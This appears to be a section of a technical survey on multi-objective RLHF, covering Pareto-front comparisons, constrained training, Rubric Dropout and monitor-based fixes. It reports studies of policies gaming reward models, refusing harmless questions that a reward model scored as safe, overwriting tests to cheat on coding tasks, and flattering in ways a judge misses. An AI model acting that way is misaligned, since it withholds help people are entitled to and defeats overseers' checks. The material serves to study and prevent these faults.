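MODPO, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, still trains one policy for each set of weights but makes each run cheaper by extending DPO. Suppose the comparisons are about helpfulness and a reward model $r_s$ scores safety. With weights $w_h$ and $w_s$, the loss for each pair is

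$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_h}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right] - \frac{w_s}{w_h}\big[r_s(y_w) - r_s(y_l)\big]\right).$$

If the more helpful response is also safer, the last term makes the policy favour it more strongly. If it is less safe, the term weakens that preference, and with a large enough safety weight the policy learns to prefer the other response. When $w_s$ is zero, this is ordinary DPO.

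On questions designed to provoke harmful answers, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning with the same weights. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing to answer is an easy way for a policy to be harmless. For this test, the researchers relabeled the training data with two existing reward models. Because those models defined the true preferences, they could also score the results fairly. The researchers then repeated the comparison with real human preferences, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges instead of human evaluators, and got a similar front.

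### Comparisons from 2026

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of serving different priorities, all based on Llama 2 7B. Their method, MAESTRO, trains a single model to follow priorities given in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, it shifts sampling towards the priorities that the policy currently serves worst. The table gives the mean hypervolume and standard deviation over five training seeds for two tasks, answering questions from the BeaverTails dataset and summarising Reddit posts.

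| Method | How it covers different priorities | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | One model, with priorities in the prompt | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |
| Bone Soups | Averages models trained on mixed rewards | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |
| Rewarded Soups | Averages models trained on one reward each | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Panacea | One model, with priorities set in its layers | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
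| Rewards-in-Context | One model, with target scores in the prompt | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |

MAESTRO's lead on harmlessness and helpfulness is large compared with the variation between seeds. On summaries, it is indistinguishable from Bone Soups, and a single run of each could have put either one first.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested newer models in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, trains two adapters (small sets of added parameters) together and mixes them in the proportion the user requests. Two Beaver reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. With Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874, compared with 0.776 for the best alternative, a model given its priorities in the prompt. Averaging separately trained adapters, as in Rewarded Soups, reached 0.743. With Olmo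 3 7B, however, a method that routes prompts among separately trained adapters scored higher than LambdaMix, 0.784 to 0.763.

The gaps look small partly because the reference point is far away. The untrained Qwen model already covers an area of 0.685, more than three quarters of LambdaMix's. LambdaMix's gain over the untrained model is about twice that of the best alternative.

The same study shows that a wider range of trade-offs isn't necessarily better. With Qwen3.6-27B on mathematics problems with formatting instructions, accuracy varied by 0.77 across the routing method's settings and by 0.48 across LambdaMix's. But LambdaMix had the larger hypervolume, 0.890 against 0.823, because much of the routing method's extra range consisted of less accurate models. The study also adds to the mixed evidence on normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does. Separate normalisation enlarged LambdaMix's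 front for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, for two of four on mathematics, and for neither of the two tested on a rewriting task.

A front can also show that a set of methods only trades one attribute for another. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on simulated tasks with software tools. Some runs trained on safety, some on helpfulness, some on one after the other, and some on both together. Either Qwen 3 32B or GPT-5 mini supplied the training labels, and the other scored the results. Averaged over three seeds, the changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a single downward-sloping line ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both attributes together only produced another point on that line.

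One task asked the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without specifying the new dose. An untrained Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. An agent that uses its tools to find a safe course before acting can score 3 on both, and the training data included models that did well on both. The line therefore shows the limit of this training rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and helpfulness. Plaut notes that the combined training had far fewer usable comparisons, which may explain its poor results.

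### Axes that training has already optimised

If the axes are the rewards used in training, a policy can move the front outwards by exploiting them. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the same responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context had apparently learned to score well on particular reward models without learning the qualities they were meant to measure.

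The new scores also revealed a fault in every method. On another dataset, policies told to prioritise harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these needless refusals highly, so they looked like safe behaviour on the original plot, but the held-out reward model penalised them.

Karouzos and Aletras do not mention a second pair of reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so LambdaMix's lead on those two attributes seems to be measured with the same scores it was trained to raise. Plaut trains with one evaluator and plots the scores of another, which is safer and takes little extra effort.

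### Axes that overlap

If both scores reward length, the front may shrink to a single checkpoint even if helpfulness and safety actually conflict. If one score rewards length and the other penalises it, the plot will show a trade-off that may have little to do with the attributes on the axes. Lee and colleagues also plotted humour against helpfulness. Their humour score favours brief, casual replies and their helpfulness score favours detailed ones, so part of that front may only reflect differences in answer length.

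They measured the overlap by checking how often two reward models ranked the same pair of responses in the same order. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, the models agreed on only 26% of pairs, so improving one score usually meant lowering the other. For summary quality and faithfulness, they agreed on 44%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. There was little trade-off between these two, and with a different model for summary quality, MAESTRO's front collapsed to one point. The team can run this check on its starting model before training. If two scores overlap by definition, it can also rewrite the instructions that define them. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the standard helpfulness instructions because the original version effectively counted completing the task safely as part of helpfulness.

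### Noise

Suppose two checkpoints are equally helpful and equally safe, and the errors in their helpfulness and safety scores are independent. The one that scores higher on helpfulness has an even chance of also scoring higher on safety, so half the time one checkpoint will appear to dominate the other.

Noise also inflates a front, just as it inflates the score of a checkpoint chosen because it scored highest. Zhou and colleagues tested each MODPO run every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results that were on a front. This makes the plots easier to read, but the plotted points are probably somewhat too high for every method.

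The remedy is again to test on a second set of prompts. *The Safety Operator* (2026), a study of how strongly models express their safety instructions, found 11 checkpoints that allowed fewer successful attacks and refused fewer harmless requests than the baseline. On a separate test set, ten of the 11 still improved on both measures. For one of them, successful attacks fell by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 6.7.

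Results from small test sets need care. LambdaMix's rewriting task used 111 comments, and its tables have no error bars. An evaluator judged whether each rewritten comment still revealed a personal detail, so one judgment changed that score by 0.009. With Qwen3.5-9B, the best version of LambdaMix had a hypervolume 0.0085 higher than that of the strongest alternative.

### Unequal tuning and distance

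A front can lie further out because its method was tuned more carefully. Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soups could collapse at some values of its main setting, including the one suggested in its original paper, so they used another value for their comparison. They also trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates. The rate changed both fronts, but MAESTRO's was better at all three, which is stronger evidence than a comparison at one rate. They could not reproduce the wide front reported in the original paper on another method, MO-ODPO, and they attribute this to their own setup rather than to the method.

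The number of models can also affect hypervolume, because extra points can enlarge the area but never reduce it. LambdaMix's hypervolume comes from 11 settings, while there were only five separately trained GRPO policies. For a fair comparison, a team could evaluate the same number of settings for each method.

Methods may also differ in how far they move from the starting model, and a slightly higher reward may not be worth a much larger move. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared KL divergence as a third quantity. With a weak KL penalty, MODPO and reinforcement learning gained about the same reward at the same divergence. With a strong penalty, MODPO's lead in reward was larger, but it also moved somewhat further from the starting model.

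Models trained with the same penalty can still diverge by different amounts. Lee and colleagues weakened MAESTRO's penalty to suit a model that serves many priorities, and its front improved. But they had also raised the limit on divergence, which they say may explain part of the gain. It helps to label each point with its measured divergence and compare the fronts at similar values.

### Too many attributes

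With more attributes, fewer checkpoints dominate one another. Suppose a team scores ten checkpoints on two unrelated attributes. It sorts them by helpfulness, from highest to lowest. The checkpoint in position $k$ is on the front only if it is the safest of the first $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. The expected number on the front is therefore

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 2.9 .$$

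We write this sum as $H_{10}$. With three attributes, the checkpoint in position $k$ is on the front only if it is on the front of the first $k$ for the other two attributes, which has probability $H_k/k$. Adding these probabilities gives an expected 5.1 checkpoints on the front. The same reasoning gives 6.9 with four attributes and 8.1 with five, so with five the front would exclude only about two of the ten checkpoints. The front is smaller when scores rise together and larger when they conflict.

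Adding an attribute never removes a checkpoint from the front unless checkpoints are tied. If D gives shorter answers than C, it joins the front when the team adds concision, even if the team cares little about the difference. It is better to plot the two or three attributes that should decide the choice and treat the rest as checks. For an attribute with a target range, such as verbosity, the axis should show the distance from the target.

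### Choosing a checkpoint from the front

A front narrows the choice, but the team still has to pick a checkpoint. A model that refuses every request may score perfectly on safety, which can be enough to put it on the front. Setting minimum scores first excludes such models. If the team requires a safety score of at least 0.80, A and B remain, and B is more helpful. Minimum scores can also select checkpoints that a weighted sum would miss. With A, E and C on the front and a minimum safety score of 0.75, E is the most helpful checkpoint left. A team can also build a minimum into training as a constraint.

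Because scores are noisy, a checkpoint should clear the minimum by a margin. If B's 0.85 is a pass rate on 300 random prompts, its 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.89, which is entirely above the 0.80 minimum. A measured 0.82 would not be enough, because its interval would extend below 0.80.

If several checkpoints pass, the team can apply priorities that it wrote down before seeing the results. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this order to choose among candidate responses. It applies minimum levels, finds the front, and then ranks what is left with a weighted sum that includes a penalty for the largest weighted shortfall. With two attributes scored from 0 to 1, the formula is

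$$w_h h + w_s s - \lambda \max\big(w_h(1-h),\; w_s(1-s)\big),$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the helpfulness and safety scores. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55 and $\lambda = 1$, A gets 0.585, C gets 0.580 and E gets 0.609. The penalty makes E the winner because it has no serious weakness.

Often nobody can state the weights in advance, and people find it easier to judge specific trade-offs. Moving from checkpoint A to B raises helpfulness by 0.10 and lowers safety by 0.05. Moving from B to C raises helpfulness by another 0.10 but lowers safety by 0.15. If the safety score is a pass rate, failures rise from 10% to 15% and then to 30%. Whoever is responsible for the release can decide whether each step is worth it after reading responses from both checkpoints, especially on prompts where only one of them failed the safety check. Rame and colleagues argue that choosing after training is more transparent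 than letting engineers fix the trade-off beforehand, but this holds only if the team records which checkpoints it rejected and why.

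## Responding when a component score raises an alarm

When a component score falls, the team should find out why before it changes the reward. Raising the component's weight can help if the score is right and had too little influence on training. If the judge is wrong, the extra weight trains the policy to fit the judge's mistake.

### Finding the fault

These steps run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

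1. **Repeat the measurement.** Rescore the saved responses from both checkpoints, then test both checkpoints on new prompts.
2. **Read responses.** Start with prompts on which the verdict changed, and add some on which it didn't.
3. **Consult a held-out evaluator** on the attribute that fell.
4. **Decide where the fault lies,** using the table below.
5. **Intervene,** with one change at a time.

| Fault | Typical evidence | What to change |
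|---|---|---|
| The score | People and the held-out evaluator see no fall | The judge or reward head |
| The weights | The fall is real, but gains on other scores outweigh it | The weights, or how the scores combine |
| Missing attributes | Responses have a fault that no component penalises | The list of criteria |
| The policy | The reward fell too, or the policy lost a skill that training rarely uses | The prompts, the training settings or the starting checkpoint |

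The run can usually continue during the first steps, as long as the team has saved a checkpoint from before the fall.

### A false alarm and a real fall

In an invented example, the safety pass rate on 300 fixed prompts drops from 0.90 to 0.80 while the average answer grows from 250 to 420 words. Of the 300 prompts, 36 go from pass to fail and 6 from fail to pass, so the drop is nearly five standard errors. The old responses still score 0.90 when the team rescores them, so the judge probably hasn't changed. New prompts show a similar drop.

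Two people then read the 42 pairs of answers whose verdict changed, without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. They consider 31 of the 36 newly failing answers safe. In most of these, the judge had marked a warning as missing when it was in the last paragraph. The readers also check 60 pairs with unchanged verdicts, in case the judge is passing unsafe answers, and find no difference between the checkpoints. A held-out judge from another model family scores the checkpoints 0.91 and 0.90.

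To test the explanation, the team moves the warning to the top of those 31 answers and changes nothing else, and 27 of them now pass. The fault is in the score, so the team rewrites the judge's instructions, checks the new version against human ratings and rescores every saved checkpoint. If the team had raised the safety weight instead, the policy would probably have learned to write shorter answers or to put warnings first. The safety curve would have recovered, and the team would have thought the fix had worked.

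In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where answers also grew longer, the fall in appropriateness was real and occurred in every run. Its apparent size depended on the held-out judge, because a judge from the training judge's family was more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of the physicians' criteria on which the same-family judge passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. A team with only the same-family judge might have accepted the loss in exchange for better coverage.

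Unstable training was an unlikely cause, because coverage, the kind of score that training rewarded, was rising. A variant that encouraged more exploration but kept the same reward lost just as much. Grouping the criteria and adding a general criterion each recovered part of the loss, so the fault lay partly in how the scores were combined and partly in what the rubric left out. A team can look for such gaps by sorting its criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, into those that reward content and those that penalise faults. If scores improve only on the first group, the reward probably needs more criteria of the second kind.

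### Stopping early or going back

A team that saves checkpoints can stop training late and still use an earlier one, so late detection mainly wastes computing time. To choose that checkpoint, the team needs a signal that starts falling when quality does, because the training reward often keeps rising after quality has begun to decline.

Training loss is also a poor guide to which jobs to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) simulated a platform running many training jobs and compared rules for stopping those with reward hacking. A rule that waited for the loss to level off had a precision of about 52%, so nearly half of the jobs it stopped were healthy, because the loss levelled off at a similar point in both kinds of job. A rule based on periodic evaluations was at least 24 percentage points more precise at every noise level tested. However, evaluating only after every 30% of a job caught the decline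 so late that it saved less than 1% of the running time. The researchers programmed the hacking into the simulation, so these figures may not carry over to real runs.

Some signals come from inside the reward model. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues describes an index for finding outlying responses in a reward model's internal representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector called MOP to decide when to stop training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to others trained with the same reward model but without early stopping, including one with a KL penalty. The self-internalization gap is another possible signal that doesn't require an outside judge.

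With several components, there may be no good time to stop training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that each component stops being a useful proxy at a different value. For example, safety may have been falling for hundreds of steps by the time helpfulness peaks.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't repair the reward, so if the team resumes training with the same reward, the policy will probably learn the same shortcut again. In the medical runs, going back would also have preserved little of the training, because most of the loss came early.

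### Constraining a score

If the score is sound but the policy keeps trading it away, the team can set a limit for it instead of a fixed weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for safety. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$, which should score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. The policy then had to solve

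$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0 .$$

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to constrain every response, but that is hard with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost. The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. If every harmful answer has a cost of 2 and every safe one has a cost of −1, a $d$ of 0 allows up to a third of answers to be harmful, and a $d$ of 0.7 allows up to a tenth.

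The Lagrangian method replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight $\lambda$, the multiplier, adjusts itself:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)\Big].$$

Training alternates between updating the policy with the current multiplier and updating the multiplier. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it keeps to it. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a version for GRPO. If component $k$ has a target $c_k$ and an average score $\bar r_k$ in the current batch, the two steps are

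$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - \bar r_k)\}, \qquad A = A_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k ,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, $A_0$ is the advantage on the main reward and $A_k$ is the advantage on component $k$. Suppose the safety target is 0.90, $\eta$ is 2 and the multiplier starts at 0. An average of 0.80 raises it to 0.2. If the next two batches average 0.85 and 0.93, it goes to 0.3 and then back to 0.24.

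When a constraint is active, the safety score tends to stay near its target, so a flat score curve gives little information. The multiplier is more useful to watch, because if it keeps rising, the policy needs increasing pressure to stay within the limit.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its answers harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards, and its helpfulness also improved. The second and third rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint was not the only cause. A narrower test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights improved one attribute at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 judged the improvements smaller than with the multiplier.

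Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to stop scores from rising too far. They define a score's proxy point as the value beyond which further increases coincide with lower true quality. In their test, GPT-2 wrote the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how similar that line was to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent. An average of other text measures stood in for true quality.

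The best policy brought both scores to their proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original model. A multiplier could turn negative, which pushed down a score that had overshot. This policy was also more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times longer than planned. But thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and finding the right ones took ten runs and repeated access to the true measure. Searching for thresholds within a single run saved a lot of computing, though the researchers warn that the range of workable thresholds in their task was small. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a learned reward model and found that multipliers stayed high too long after the policy had met its constraints. It limited them with simple clipping instead of the original smooth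 function.

Other later work has focused on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version whose trained model should meet it with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the Lagrangian guarantee holds only for an average over policies, which is impractical for a large model. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit.

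*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximised safety while requiring a minimum helpfulness score. The shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on test data, but these figures come from the learned scores themselves. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also adds multipliers to GRPO. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation.

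All these methods depend on the score being right. In the false alarm above, a constraint would have raised the safety multiplier automatically and pushed the policy towards shorter answers before anyone had read a response.

### Randomly omitting criteria

If the policy is exploiting particular criteria, the team can make the reward less predictable. Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step but keeps at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria in that step, so GRPO can still compare them. Evaluation uses the full rubric, and the method needs no extra judge calls.

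Suppose one response beats its group's average by 6 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 3 points. The first lead is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.2. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from a response whose lead depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

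The table gives the stronger judge's average score from steps 400 to 600, in percent, for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

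The largest gains are 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical gain disappeared in a repeat run, which scored 23.1. No other setting in the table was run twice, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The science gain at the largest size is more convincing because it appeared at both dropout rates.

At step 600, the largest model met more of the criteria that need substantive answers when trained with 50% dropout than without it. In medicine, dropout raised its pass rate for taking account of the user's context from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the rate for communication barely changed. In science, the pass rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for comparisons and from 52.4% to 64.8% for discussion of limitations, but stayed at 0.5% for citations. The pattern was weaker in the four-billion-parameter model, where 30% dropout lowered the score for context from 34.0% to 26.7%.

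Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. In medicine, the best checkpoints scored 30.9% to 31.5% with or without dropout. A team that can afford the stronger judge could therefore do about as well in medicine by stopping at the peak instead of using dropout.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most. That did worse than leaving the reward unchanged (27.0% against 28.2% in medicine), perhaps because the policy was exploiting those same criteria. Dropping 60% of the criteria also did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. A team might want to exempt safety criteria from dropout, but the researchers haven't tested that.

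### Adding penalties for faults seen in training

Omitting criteria can't penalise a fault that the rubric never mentions. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by changing the rubric during training. The policy, based on Qwen3-8B, searches the web and writes long answers with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 read several responses to a prompt along with the existing criteria, then wrote new criteria. Some rewarded strengths the rubric had missed, and others penalised faults. For example, a policy can improve its citation score by copying passages word for word from its sources, and a new criterion can penalise that.

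To limit the amount of scoring, the program dropped any added criterion on which all the responses scored the same, then kept those with the most widely spread scores. This pruning could let a fault return unnoticed, because once a penalty has eliminated the fault, every response gets the same score and the criterion is dropped. A team that uses this method should keep the retired penalties in its evaluation set.

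Training without the changing criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. The experiment removed the new rewards and the new penalties together, so we can't tell how much the penalties contributed. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean better benchmark scores. When the criteria change from step to step, the team can't use the reward curve to track progress and needs a fixed set of prompts and criteria instead.

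### Penalising or excluding flagged responses

If the team knows what the fault looks like, it can use a judge or classifier as a monitor to flag responses that contain it. Training can then subtract a penalty from the rewards of flagged responses or exclude those responses. A large enough penalty makes a flagged response less probable. An excluded response has no influence, because training compares only the others.

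*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares these options on programming problems that Qwen3-4B could cheat on by overwriting the tests. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. When cheating started to spread, the policy could solve about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned about 1.55 points on average (0.5 + 0.35 × 3), while cheating earned 3.5.

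Suppose the penalty is 3 points and the monitor is wrong about a random 10% of responses. Cheating is then worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, and an honest attempt is worth 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so the penalty makes honest attempts the better choice. If the monitor is wrong half the time, cheating is worth 2.0 and an honest attempt 0.05, so cheating is the better choice. If flagged responses are excluded instead of penalized, a mistaken flag removes a useful example but doesn't discourage honest work.

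In ten runs per setting, light or infrequent penalties failed to prevent cheating. Heavier penalties worked better, but under the heaviest, 40% of runs ended with a policy that gave only wrong answers. Training on a monitor can also make it less reliable. Wong and colleagues recommend exclusion over penalties when the monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Exclusion still allowed some cheating, and it had no advantage when the monitor was a language-model judge.

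The results also varied by task. In a medical chat task, the fault was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Combining exclusion with a more sensitive probe and easier prompts reduced this to the level seen in runs whose reward had no such loophole, with little loss of performance. In a biography task, where the fault was inventing facts, exclusion did slightly worse than a penalty, and a stronger judge with a lower threshold for applying penalties worked much better.

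Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run on the hard programming problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set, probably because honest attempts receive more reward when the policy can solve more problems. All of these tests used one small model and faults the researchers already knew about. No intervention eliminated the faults without reducing performance.

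### Evaluating the fix

A diagnostic becomes a training target once the team adds it to the reward. Suppose the team detects flattery by asking a judge a yes-or-no question, then adds that question to the reward. The flattery score will probably improve, but the policy may only have learned to flatter in ways the judge doesn't recognise. Before training resumes, the team needs a second measure of flattery that uses new prompts and either a different judge or human raters.

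The same applies to fixes that add no new score. New weights, a constraint or a longer rubric can change which responses earn the most reward, so an evaluator that was reliable on the old responses may not be on the new ones. Rubric Dropout eventually trains on every criterion, so a high score on the full rubric isn't independent evidence. In medicine, the largest model's training reward was almost the same with and without dropout, and only the stronger judge's scores showed which policy was better.

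The clearest test of a fix is to resume training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the fix and once without. Shao and colleagues did this with their citation reward and found similar performance in both branches, so the reward apparently made little difference. A team that runs only the branch with the fix can mistake a chance recovery for a successful fix. The comparison should cover every attribute, since a penalty that restores safety may do so by making the policy refuse more harmless requests.
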